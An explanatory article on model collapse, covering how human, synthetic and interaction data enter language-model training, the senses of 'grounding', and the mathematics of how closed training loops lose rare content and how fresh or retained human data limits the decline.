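# Can ongoing human interaction ground AI systems and keep them from learning only from themselves?

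## How human and machine-written data enter training

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, built by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the program predicts existing text well. People wrote nearly all the text used to train the first such models. Since then, models have produced large amounts of web pages, program code, practice questions and replies to users, and some of that output is used to train later models. Training becomes a closed loop when each model learns from the output of the one before it. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, use the term "model collapse" for the decline in performance that can follow. People also continue to interact with the models by asking questions, complaining, choosing between answers and publishing. Whether this contact keeps the models tied to the world, or models and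 people end up repeating each other, depends on what enters training and where it came from.

### Predicting the next word

Before training, software cuts text into tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The idea is old; *RLP* (2025), a paper on pretraining methods, traces it to a 1951 paper by Claude Shannon. Multiplying the probabilities together gives the probability of a whole passage,

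$$P_\theta(w_1 w_2 \cdots w_n) = P_\theta(w_1)\; P_\theta(w_2 \mid w_1)\; P_\theta(w_3 \mid w_1 w_2) \cdots P_\theta(w_n \mid w_1 \cdots w_{n-1}),$$

where $w_1$ is the first token, $w_2$ the second and so on, the bar means "given", and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower a penalty. For each token that really does come next, the penalty is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the model gave it, and training works on the average over the whole text. Suppose a page in the training text contains the words "The footbridge at Tarn Mill reopened in March". If the model gives "March" a probability of 1/8 after the preceding words, the penalty is three bits. An adjustment that raises the probability to 1/2 cuts it to one.

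The penalty measures how well the model's probabilities fit the text, and nothing in the formula refers to the bridge itself. Training on a false sentence that appears on many pages therefore raises that sentence's probability, just as it would for a true one. The formula also has no term for who or what wrote the sentence.

Pretraining, the first and longest stage, applies this procedure to an enormous collection of text. Most developers disclose little about it, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate versions for a whole family of models with *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). These models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve code, mathematics and question answering, and then on 50 or 100 billion tokens for handling long documents. For the larger model, these stages took about 47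 of the 56 days of training.

### From text predictor to assistant

After pretraining, a model is called a base model. It only continues text and does not follow instructions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, notes that it also reproduces misinformation from its training text. Developers therefore train it further on example requests paired with good replies, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

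Preference training usually comes next. It adjusts the model toward outputs that people, or a model of people's judgments, rate higher. In the classic version people compare two replies to the same request, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly people would rate a reply. The reward model gives each reply a score $r$, and the usual formula turns a gap between scores into a predicted choice:

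$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

Equal scores mean even odds, and a two-point lead means that people should pick $A$ about 88% of the time. Developers then train the language model to produce replies that score highly, without anyone having to read them. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

A newer kind of training uses a verifier, a program that tests whether an output is correct. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, contrasts the learned judge used in preference training with verifiers such as unit tests and exact-match checks. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at an arithmetic problem, and the verifier scores each right answer 1 and each wrong answer 0. If two attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25. Training makes the successful attempts more probable because they score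 0.75 above the average, and makes the other six less probable because they score 0.25 below it. If all eight succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. For this reason, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the developers of Olmo 3 removed problems that their model already solved too often.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the dominant approach for reasoning models and agents (models that carry out tasks with tools). Its leading example is DeepSeek-R1, which showed that a model could learn elaborate reasoning from rules that check its format and answers, without any human preference data.

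### Three routes back into training

Suppose a chatbot tells a walker that the footbridge at Tarn Mill, an invented place, reopened in March, but the bridge is still shut.

The walker copies the sentence into a web page of walking tips. A crawler, a program that downloads pages in bulk, fetches the page, and the next pretraining collection contains the sentence under a human's name. Developers filter what they crawl, but they mostly check surface features. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) documents an extreme case involving Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of automatically generated nonsense. The nonsense is produced from simple word-sequence statistics, not by a language model, and is plainly incoherent. One passage sets the Red Sox against the Dutch. Yet a page of it appeared in FineWeb, a public training collection, after the language filter scored it as English with a confidence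 of 0.985. FineWeb keeps only 3.0% of the archived maze pages, but a fluent sentence about a footbridge would presumably be more likely to pass.

The second route doesn't require publication. Developers ask a model to write training data, called synthetic data, and deliberately add it to the next training set. A request for practice questions about country walks might yield "Can walkers cross at Tarn Mill? Yes, since March", and that false answer would be included. Developers use synthetic data because the supply of good human text is growing more slowly than the amount that larger training runs can use, as *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) explains. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data firm DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for Arcee's model Trinity Large, which trained on 17 trillion tokens from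 a mix of 20 trillion.

About 6.5 trillion of DatologyAI's tokens were rephrasings of web pages, which blur the distinction between human and machine-written data. A model rewrote existing documents, for instance in another format. If a document was a local council's notice that a bridge is shut, the rephrasing also contains that fact, in a machine's words. The rephrasing is still not fresh human data, which means newly collected data that people produced about the world and did not copy from a model. The share of a training set that is fresh human data is its fresh fraction.

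The third route is through interaction data, the records of people using a deployed model, including their messages, corrections and ratings. The walker may believe the chatbot and type, "Since the Tarn Mill bridge is open again, how long is the loop?", or press the thumbs-up button. Another walker, who found a chain across the steps that morning, may reply, "No, it's still shut." In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a model sort the user messages in a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. About 26.5% of the messages were renewed attempts at a request with some feedback or clarification, and only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. Most of the rest were plain requests.

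One model can get data by all three routes. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists text from Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages) and from OpenAI's own crawler, interactions with ChatGPT and Codex where users' settings allow it, and synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists similar sources, including some synthetic data from models that the company never put on the market.

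European law requires these documents, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The required form asks for sizes only in broad ranges, and neither summary states what fraction of the data is fresh. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a review of 80 such summaries by the Irish research group AIAL, found that vague and incomplete information was a general problem.

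### What people can add

People can supply new facts and new ways of expressing things. A walker who writes that a flight of steps has been chained off adds something that no model could have worked out from older text, and so does someone who coins a word or thinks of a new argument. Developers also commission such material, as OpenAI did when it had experienced professionals create examples of the work they do.

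Selection adds less at a time. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the document that Anthropic published about the model's training and tests, says that crowd workers help through "preference selection". A choice between two replies conveys at most one bit of information, and a choice among eight at most three. There is a further limit, which shows in a formula from Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*. If a model gives reply $y$ to request $x$ with probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, and an outside signal $S$ decides which replies to keep, the kept replies follow

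$$\pi^{\text{acc}}(y \mid x, S) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, a(x,y;S),$$

where $a$ is 1 for a reply that passes and 0 for one that fails. Because $a$ multiplies $\pi$, filtering can shift weight among replies the model already produces but cannot introduce one it never produces. If every candidate has the bridge open, picking the best of them leaves it open.

Correction means telling the model that an output is wrong, with or without saying what would be right. "No, it's still shut" also gives the right answer. In one of Jin and colleagues' methods, a model rewrites its answer in response to the user's complaint, and training then favours the rewrite over the original. The text that enters training is machine-written, even though the reason for the change came from a person. The walking-tips page is the reverse case, since a person wrote it but one of its facts came from a chatbot, so authorship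 doesn't reliably show where information came from.

### Three meanings of "grounding"

Researchers often call whatever ties a system to the world its "grounding", but they mean different things by the word. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) treats it as a property of the training loop, which is grounded when some corrective influence does more than reproduce what the model already outputs. That influence can come from old human data that the developers kept, an experiment or a proof checker. A plainer name for it is outside information, meaning anything that enters the loop and was not already in the model.

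Philosophers more often mean referential grounding, the connection between a word and the thing in the world it is about. "Paris" refers to the city of Paris, and arguably so does a map of the city. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, count five notions of grounding in the literature and say that people conflate them. They think referential grounding is the one that determines whether a model's words mean anything apart from how readers interpret them.

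In the study of conversation, grounding means building common ground, which is what the parties know they both understand. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) summarises the theory that a remark joins the common ground only after the parties have enough evidence that they have understood and accepted it. The same paper cites a 2024 finding by Shaikh and colleagues that language models do less grounding than people and tend to presume common ground. In *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021) found that computer scientists had been using the word for almost any link between text and data. They distinguish a system that looks up the weather in a database, and takes the database as given, from one that asks which town the user means and waits for confirmation.

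Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another. The walker and the chatbot can carefully establish which bridge they mean and agree that it is open, and so have common ground, even though the bridge is closed. Chandu and colleagues allow that what two partners agree on need not match the facts. Reference doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since a false sentence about the Tarn Mill bridge still refers to that bridge. And a model that trains against a proof checker receives outside information without holding a conversation. Its improvement would not settle whether its words refer to anything, and a chatbot's failure to ask clarifying questions would not show that its successors will collapse.

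### The hopeful claim and its condition

The optimistic view is that AI systems cannot end up learning only from themselves, because people keep talking to them. Jin and colleagues make a weaker claim, that future models "must learn from natural human interaction", but for reasons an optimist would share. Conversations arise from what people are trying to do, and their content changes with people's goals and circumstances. Users can also explain what went wrong, whereas a rater could only mark one answer as worse. On this view, millions of conversations every working day give models new information about the world.

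The claim depends on a condition: the human signal must carry information that is independent of the model. Li and colleagues make this exact. Let $X$ be the truth about whatever the model is supposed to get right, $Z_t$ the model after $t$ rounds of training, and $S$ a signal from outside. The mutual information $I(X;Z_t)$ is the number of bits that the model holds about the truth. When a model trains only on its own output, a theorem called the data processing inequality says that this number cannot rise:

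$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t).$$

With an outside signal the limit becomes

$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t) + I(X;S \mid Z_t).$$

The last term is the information the signal adds about the truth beyond everything already in the model. Suppose $X$ is whether the bridge is open, and the model has no information either way. A walker who has been there can supply up to one bit, but even a thousand users who only read the chatbot's answer and clicked thumbs-up supply none.

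Independence in this sense doesn't require disagreement; someone who crosses the bridge and confirms that it is open also adds information. A positive last term doesn't guarantee improvement, because the inequality only sets an upper limit, and training may not use all the information in the signal. The signal must also stay independent from round to round, because if a judge's standards move with the model, the system is learning from itself again. Li and colleagues describe a judge model that learned from its own earlier verdicts and became harsher each round until it rejected nearly everything, although the answers had not changed.

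Data collected from people does not necessarily ground an AI system. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers who collect data from paid online workers. In their responses, 24 described the machine-written answers that workers submit as more homogeneous, and 11 mentioned how hard these answers are to detect. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they concern data that developers would label as human. Zenil and colleagues argue that people are not strictly needed, as long as a system keeps some channel through which evidence from the world can prove it wrong. A measuring instrument can be such a channel. A chat log may or may not be one, because the same message that a bridge is open could come from someone who crossed it that morning or from someone who asked the chatbot.

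## What happens when models train only on model output

The simplest loop to analyse receives no new outside information. People write the first corpus, a model trains on it and writes a second corpus of the same size, the next model trains only on that, and so on. Developers of large models don't train them this way, but the case shows what a loop loses when nothing new comes in.

### How chance removes rare items

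Start with a model that makes no mistakes, in the sense that it gives each word exactly the probability that matches the word's frequency in the training text. If a word has frequency $p$ and the model writes $n$ words independently, the chance that the word never appears is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If a word has a frequency of 1/1000, the chance that it never appears in a corpus of 1,000 words is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. The next model then learns a frequency of zero, and neither it nor its successors ever write the word. A word that does appear runs a similar risk in the next generation. The chance that it has disappeared rises to about 53% after two generations and 84% after ten.

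A model trained on a larger corpus is less likely to lose this word. In 10,000 words it would appear about ten times, and the chance of losing it in one round would be less than 1 in 20,000. But an item that appears only once per corpus on average has the same 37% chance of being lost whether the corpus has a thousand words or a trillion, and human text contains many names and facts that appear only once, such as those in a council's notice about the footbridge at Tarn Mill.

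This loss is a little less permanent in real language models, because a neural network gives some probability even to words that never appeared in a given context in its training data. A lost word can therefore return, though the model could recover a lost fact only by a lucky guess.

Quantities that vary smoothly, such as people's heights, narrow in a similar way. Suppose a program fits a bell curve to 100 heights, draws 100 new heights from the curve, fits a new curve to those and repeats. The usual method, maximum likelihood, chooses the parameters that make the sample most probable. For the variance, which measures spread, this means averaging the squared distances from the sample's own mean. That mean sits in the middle of the sample, so the distances come out slightly too small:

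$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2_{t+1}] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma^2_t.$$

With $n = 100$, the expected variance shrinks by 1% each generation, to about 37% of its original value after 100 generations.

Even with the standard correction for this bias (dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$), the variance still goes to zero with probability 1, as Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but long products of such factors tend to shrink. For example, a rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves 75% of the original. The average variance across runs stays constant because a few runs have enormous variance, even though the variance shrinks in almost all of them.

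### Why the loop ends in a state it cannot leave

Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, give a general reason for this, in work that *Physical Review Letters* published in 2026. They study exponential families, a broad class of statistical models that includes the bell curve and simple tables of frequencies. Fitting one of these models requires only certain averages from the data, which statisticians call sufficient statistics. For a frequency table they are the shares of the different items. Maximum likelihood sets the parameters so that the model's expected averages equal the averages in the sample. The next sample comes from that model, so if $\bar\phi_t$ is such an average in generation $t$,

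$$\mathbb{E}[\bar\phi_{t+1} \mid \bar\phi_t] = \bar\phi_t.$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. The standard example is a gambler's money in a series of fair bets, which goes up and down with no tendency to return to its starting amount. If the gambler can neither go into debt nor win more than the casino holds, the game ends with one side broke. Similarly, a sufficient statistic that can vary only within limits eventually reaches an absorbing state, which the process cannot leave. For instance, once every item in a corpus is the same, the next model can produce only that item.

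The martingale property also gives the probability of each ending. Suppose an item makes up $k$ of the $M$ samples in a frequency table. Its expected share never changes, so its expected final share is $k/M$. But its final share can only be 1 or 0, so the probability that it ends as the sole survivor is $k/M$. If 70 of 100 sentences about Tarn Mill call the bridge open and 30 call it shut, the loop has a 70% chance of ending with every sentence calling it open and a 30% chance of ending with every sentence calling it shut. The actual state of the bridge does not affect which ending occurs, so agreement among the late generations is not evidence about it.

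The proof covers sufficient statistics with fixed upper and lower limits. The average of squared heights has no upper limit, so the bell curve needs separate arguments, such as those Ott makes with martingales and random walks in *Context Collapse* (2025). The theorem does not cover large neural networks. Jangjoo and colleagues suspect that the martingale property holds more widely, but note that these networks have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes. They also show that a little outside data can keep some models out of absorbing states. According to Scientific Frontline's *Stopping AI Model Collapse and Data Cannibalism* (2026), they have evidence of a similar effect in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, and hope to test larger networks.

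Total collapse can take a very long time. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, calculated that in the frequency-table case the expected number of generations grows in proportion to the number of samples times the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of its variety. Assuming about a quadrillion tokens of public text, they conclude that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset. This is reassuring only about the last stage, because the 37% risk of losing an item that occurs once applies in the first generation, however large the corpus.

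### Losses from imperfect models and cautious sampling

The models described so far make errors only through chance sampling. Shumailov and colleagues describe two further kinds of error. First, a model may be too simple for its data. If a program fits one bell curve to the heights of two groups with separate peaks, it predicts many people with heights between the peaks, where there were few, and more data would not help. On its own, this error enters only in the first generation, because later models fit a bell curve to data that came from one. Second, the training procedure may fail to find the best parameters, even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Chance sampling from a frequency table can only remove items, but these two errors can add items that no person wrote, and later generations then learn from them.

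The way developers generate text matters too. A setting called temperature, $\tau$, changes a model's probabilities $p_i$ before it picks a token:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}.$$

Sampling temperatures below 1 favour tokens that are already likely, which tends to make text more predictable. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 80% and the only alternative 20%. At a temperature of 0.5, the alternative appears 5.9% of the time. If the next model learns that frequency perfectly and generates text at the same temperature, the alternative falls to 0.4%. The temperature setting causes this decline, not chance, so a larger corpus would not help. Xie and Hu warn about this effect and about two similar settings, top-k and top-p, which discard all but the most probable tokens.

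Closed-loop training can also have other outcomes. Jangjoo and colleagues cite work by Marchi and others in which it ended in random output instead of repetition. In the mathematical model of *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, learners that train on earlier learners' output can settle on a stable, structured set of data without degrading. The model's linear networks are much simpler than a language model, and the authors say the theory needs extending, but it is a counterexample to the idea that every such loop must decay into nonsense. Where a loop ends up depends on the starting data and the learner's biases, neither of which provides new observations of the world.

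### Two early experiments

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text, which lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. They then cut the Wikipedia text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model predict the 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next generation on that dataset, and ran the whole sequence five times.

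Models trained without any of the original text lost "some performance, from 20 to 28 perplexity points", as the paper puts it. Keeping a random 10% of that text left only minor damage. Individual samples showed problems that these averages did not. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the generation 9 model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The first model would have assigned most later samples a higher probability than earlier ones, which fits the narrowing that the theory predicts. But a growing number were sequences the first model would never have produced, which chance loss alone cannot explain.

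The experiment's design makes it hard to separate the causes of the decline. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so favours common phrasing. When they penalised repetition to check whether repetition explained the decline, perplexity doubled compared with the original. The generator also received real Wikipedia passages as prompts in every round, so the loop was not fully closed. Shumailov and colleagues concluded that data about genuine human interactions with AI systems would become increasingly valuable. This is close to the hopeful claim about conversation, but their experiment included no conversations.

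Alemohammad and colleagues had studied image generators a year earlier, in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023). MAD stands for "model autophagy disorder", and autophagy means self-eating. They compared a training loop that used only synthetic images, one that added synthetic images to a fixed set of real ones, and one that received new real images each round. Only the loop with new real images avoided degradation, according to the summary in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024). In one test, StyleGAN2, which generates photographic faces, trained on its original real images plus a growing set of synthetic ones. Its distance from real pictures, on a standard measure, doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off.

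### What counts as collapse

Researchers disagreed about whether that levelling off counted as collapse. Alemohammad and colleagues said it did, because the pictures were worse than before. In 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped growing. In a paper subtitled *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer and colleagues use this case to argue that when researchers seem to disagree about a result, they often disagree about what a word means.

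They read 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Three are based on a model's average error on real data, and differ on whether the error must merely rise, rise catastrophically, or grow without limit. Four are based on the model's output. Its variety may shrink toward nothing, rare cases may vanish, distinct groups may disappear or blur together, or the model may produce things unlike anything in the real data. The last is based on whether extra training data still improves models at the usual rate.

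The definition of collapse can shift within a single paper. By Schaeffer and colleagues' reading, perplexity in an earlier version of the OPT-125m experiment rose and then fell back to a plateau 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Error did not grow without limit, and they don't think rare cases vanished either. The result counts as collapse because the later models produced text the first would never have produced. For the bell curve with the corrected variance, the expected squared distance from the original curve grows without limit because the *mean* wanders, by an expected squared distance of $\sigma^2/n$ each generation, rather than because the spread shrinks.

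For the same bell curve, the variance averaged over many runs never changes, yet almost every run ends with no variety. It therefore matters whether a definition of collapse concerns the average or a single run. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore uses the probability that a single run ends at least some fixed distance from the truth. This definition seems more useful in practice because a developer trains one sequence of models.

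Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic rise in average error, mainly because such rises occur in experiments that delete all earlier data after each generation, which developers don't do. They do expect models to lose rare data, but they say nobody knows how much or how fast. At the time of their review, the theory on keeping old data covered average error but not rare cases. That is a large gap in judging whether models stay grounded in the world, because an average over trillions of tokens would barely change if every sentence about Tarn Mill disappeared or a false one appeared.

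### When models train on one another's output

The web contains text from many models, so a new model may learn from its competitors' output as well as its predecessors'. Whether a competitor's text counts as outside information depends on the competitor's sources. Suppose two chatbots learned from the same page of walking tips that the bridge at Tarn Mill is open. If one repeats this, the other learns nothing new. But if the second chatbot had also been trained on council notices licensed by its developer, its statement that the bridge is shut would be new information for the first, even though a machine wrote it.

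In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) studied pairs of small language models that trained on each other's output. One model began with science questions and the other with school mathematics problems, and both also trained on a shared collection of books. In each of 15 generations, the models trained on a mixture of their original human data and text they had both generated. With equal parts of each, the science model's average penalty on mathematics fell from 3.1 to 1.8, and the mathematics model's penalty on science fell from 5.1 to 3.5. Each did about as well as before on its own subject. When the new training data was entirely synthetic, both models still improved on the other's subject but got worse at their own, and the mathematics model's penalty on mathematics rose from 1.8 to 2.2. These results are for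 OPT models with 350 million parameters. The pattern was similar in two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.2.

The exchange also made the models more alike. In the smaller Llama pair, the similarity between the two models' answers (maximum 1) rose from 0.73 to 0.88 on science and from 0.88 to 0.93 on mathematics. Without the exchange, it fell on both. The experiment is limited as evidence about closed loops because the models generated their text from prompts in the human-written question sets, so even the fully synthetic condition used human material in every round.

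Gains of this kind must run out. If two models train only on their own and each other's output, the data processing inequality applies to the pair. Each can gain information from the other, but together they can never hold more information about the truth than they started with. Once they have shared that information, each gains no more from the other's output than from its own. Competing models trained on the same public web pages have less to share, and Vu and colleagues note that the training sets of GPT, Llama, PaLM and Phi all included parts of Common Crawl.

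Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, worked out which models collapse in a larger network where models train on one another's output. Collapse here means that a model's error grows without limit relative to that of a model with the same amount of real data. A source is stable if it never retrains, as with natural data or a frozen model. A model collapses if it does not learn from any stable source, either directly or through other models. It also collapses if it learns, directly or through others, from a model that has no stable source.

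Under this rule, a model can collapse even when most of its data comes from people. Suppose three models train only on one another, and a fourth takes 90% of its data from people and 10% from one of the three. The fourth model still collapses, because the error in that 10% grows without limit while its share of the training data stays the same. By contrast, a model that trains entirely on synthetic data from a well-anchored model does not collapse. Adding a single arrow can make a whole network collapse if it causes a frozen model that the others depend on to start retraining on their output.

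Wu and colleagues prove this for linear regression and a wider class of standard statistical estimators, over infinitely many rounds, so the result doesn't predict how soon a commercial model would suffer. Stability also doesn't guarantee that a model stays up to date. A frozen model trained before the bridge closed can keep its successors from drifting, but they will continue to learn from its output that the bridge is open.

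Networks in which every model keeps some real data of its own may avoid collapse and still become uniform. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, measure diversity as the variance between the average outputs of different models. For a network with symmetric links and models that fit their data perfectly, they show that in the long run

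$$D_{\text{out}} \le \frac{D_{\text{data}}}{(1+\lambda\mu_2)^2},$$

where $D_{\text{data}}$ is the diversity of the models' real data, $\lambda$ is the weight of synthetic data relative to real data, and $\mu_2$ measures how well connected the network is. If four models each draw equally on the output of all four, $\mu_2$ is 1. With as much synthetic data as real data, $\lambda$ is also 1, and at most a quarter of the original diversity remains.

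Wei and colleagues then retrained four image generators, giving one all ten classes in a standard image dataset and the others only two or three, such as cats and deer. Diversity fell faster in the more densely linked networks. Generators that trained in isolation didn't become more alike as the share of synthetic data rose, but Wei and colleagues attribute their differences to instability, meaning that the models were going wrong in different ways. So neither agreement nor disagreement between models proves that they have independent knowledge.

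## How much fresh human data prevents the decline

After generating text with a model, a developer can train the next model in one of three ways. Under replacement, the developer discards the older data and trains only on the new synthetic text, as in the loops where rare words disappear. Under accumulation, the developer keeps everything, so each training set contains the original human text and the output of every model so far. Under mixing, the developer collects new human data in each generation and combines it with the latest model's output.

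Accumulation keeps the original human data in the training set but adds no new human data after the first generation. A model can learn about later changes, such as a bridge closing, only if new human data is mixed in. Published estimates of how much human data is needed range from one data point per round to many times the amount of synthetic data, largely because researchers define "preventing the decline" differently.

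### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacement with accumulation in linear regression, which is simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose people time $T$ walks, and a program predicts the time from $d$ features of the route, such as distance and climb, by giving each feature a weight. The recorded times include random variation with variance $\sigma^2$. The program then generates new times for the same routes, with random variation of the same size, and the next program learns its weights from those. Under replacement, the expected squared error of the $n$th program, not counting the random variation itself, is

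$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n.$$

The first program's error, $E_1$, is the same in both regimes. Under accumulation, the error of the $n$th program is

$$E_{\text{accumulate}} = E_1\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\cdots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right) < 1.65\,E_1.$$

After 100 generations of replacement, the error is 100 times that of the first program. With accumulation, it is about 1.63 times as large. Every generation adds new random errors, and under replacement the next program absorbs them in full. Under accumulation, batch $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the data, so its errors move the weights $1/i$ as far and add $1/i^2$ as much to the squared error. However many generations there are, these additions total less than $\pi^2/6$, or just under 1.65, times the first program's error.

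Accumulation also means training on more data, which could explain the benefit by itself. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore considered a training set that grows at the same rate but contains only the latest model's output. The terms in the sum become $1/i$ instead of $1/i^2$, and the error grows without limit, though only logarithmically. After 100 generations it is about 5.2 times the first program's error. So in this example the quantity of data accounts for much of the benefit, but only the original data keeps the error bounded.

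The same team trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Replacement raised the error on held-out stories with each generation, while accumulation kept it level or lowered it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the result supports keeping the original data, whether people or models wrote it. When the team trained an image generator on photographs of faces, its error still rose under accumulation, though more slowly than under replacement, and its later faces no longer had details such as glasses.

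Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, worked out what accumulation does to a bell curve. If each generation adds $n$ new heights to the pool, the expected variance settles at

$$\sigma_0^2\,\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt n)}{\pi/\sqrt n},$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the true variance. With 100 heights per generation that is 98.4% of the original, and with 10 it is 84%. Under replacement, almost every run loses all of its variety.

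A developer may not be able to train on an ever-growing pool, so Kazdan and colleagues also tested a version in which each model trains on a fixed-size random sample of all the data so far. The original data therefore makes up a shrinking share of each model's training data. In five settings, including language models, the error was higher than with full accumulation but lower than with replacement, and it usually levelled off.

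*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that even when the error is bounded, a model at the end of an accumulating sequence performs worse than one trained on the real data alone. This must be true in the regression example, because the later batches contain nothing about the routes missing from the first. Kazdan and colleagues found exceptions where original data was scarce. When they estimated the shape of a distribution from a few points, synthetic points sometimes filled the gaps and improved the estimate.

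### Where accumulation fails

These results concern particular models, so Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, asked which properties a model needs for accumulation to work. They consider models fitted by maximum likelihood, with $n$ new examples per round. If the model's probabilities change smoothly with its parameters, then with high probability the distance from the true parameters after $T$ rounds is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{n}$. This limit does not depend on $T$, which affects only how large $n$ must be, and that requirement grows very slowly, as a power of the logarithm of $T$. If $n$ is large enough, the guarantee still holds after 1,000 rounds, when the original data makes up 0.1% of the training set.

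Without smoothness, accumulation can fail as early as the second model. In one of Barzilai and Shamir's examples, the true data are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The available models can also give some probability to numbers between 2 and 3, and can place a spike there that gets much narrower and taller as that probability rises. The first model, trained on $n$ true numbers, fits them very well but gives a probability of roughly $1/n$ to the region between 2 and 3. It then generates $n$ numbers, and however large $n$ is, there is a fixed chance that at least one lands in that region. If one does, maximum likelihood favours a model with an extremely tall spike on that number, which requires moving a substantial share of the probability into the wrong region. The second model is then far from the truth, even though half of its training data is genuine.

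That example needs a different family of models for each sample size. In a more elaborate example, one family works for every sample size, and the number of rounds before collapse can grow as slowly with $n$ as one likes. Barzilai and Shamir call these constructions artificial and think that this kind of failure requires tiny changes in the parameters to cause huge changes in the model. They expect ordinary neural networks to meet their conditions at least approximately. However, one condition, that every change in the parameters has a measurable effect on the output, is doubtful for large networks because they have many redundant parameters. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also cite some contrary experimental evidence from a 2023 study by Martínez and others, in which an image generator with a small dataset deteriorated quickly despite accumulation.

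### One outside data point per round

The smallest published requirement for mixing is one data point per round from an outside source, which Jangjoo and colleagues showed can keep a model out of the absorbing states in which it produces only one thing. For example, suppose a coin is fair and a model has one parameter, its estimate $h$ of the chance of heads. In each round the model generates a large number of flips, someone adds $m$ flips of the real coin, and the next estimate is the share of heads among all these flips.

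With no real flips, the estimate wanders until it reaches 0 or 1 and stays there, by the martingale argument. A single real flip per round prevents this, because even a model that generates only heads will soon encounter a real tail. In the long run, the formula from Jangjoo and colleagues gives the probability of finding the parameters at a value $\theta$ as

$$p(\theta) \propto e^{-2m\,D(q\,\|\,\theta)},$$

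where $D$ measures how badly the model fits the outside source $q$. For the fair coin, this means that the estimate $h$ has a probability density proportional to

$$\left[h(1-h)\right]^{m-1}.$$

With one real flip per round ($m=1$), the exponent is zero and the density is flat. The estimate is equally likely to be near 3%, 50% or 97%, so the model avoids collapse but learns nothing about the coin. With 20 real flips per round, the standard deviation is about 0.08, and the estimate is between 42% and 58% about two-thirds of the time.

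The number of flips the model generates does not appear in the formula, provided it is large. Generating a thousand times more would make the estimate wander more slowly but dilute the real flips by the same factor, so the two effects cancel. In this example, the number of real flips matters rather than their share of the training set.

The coin also shows that such a loop wastes real data. With $m$ real flips per round, the standard deviation is $1/(2\sqrt{2m+1})$, the same as for a plain average of $2m+1$ real flips. After thousands of rounds with 20 real flips each, the model is therefore only as accurate as an average of 41 real flips. The synthetic flips gradually reduce the influence of the older real ones. A developer who had kept all the real flips would have an almost perfect estimate.

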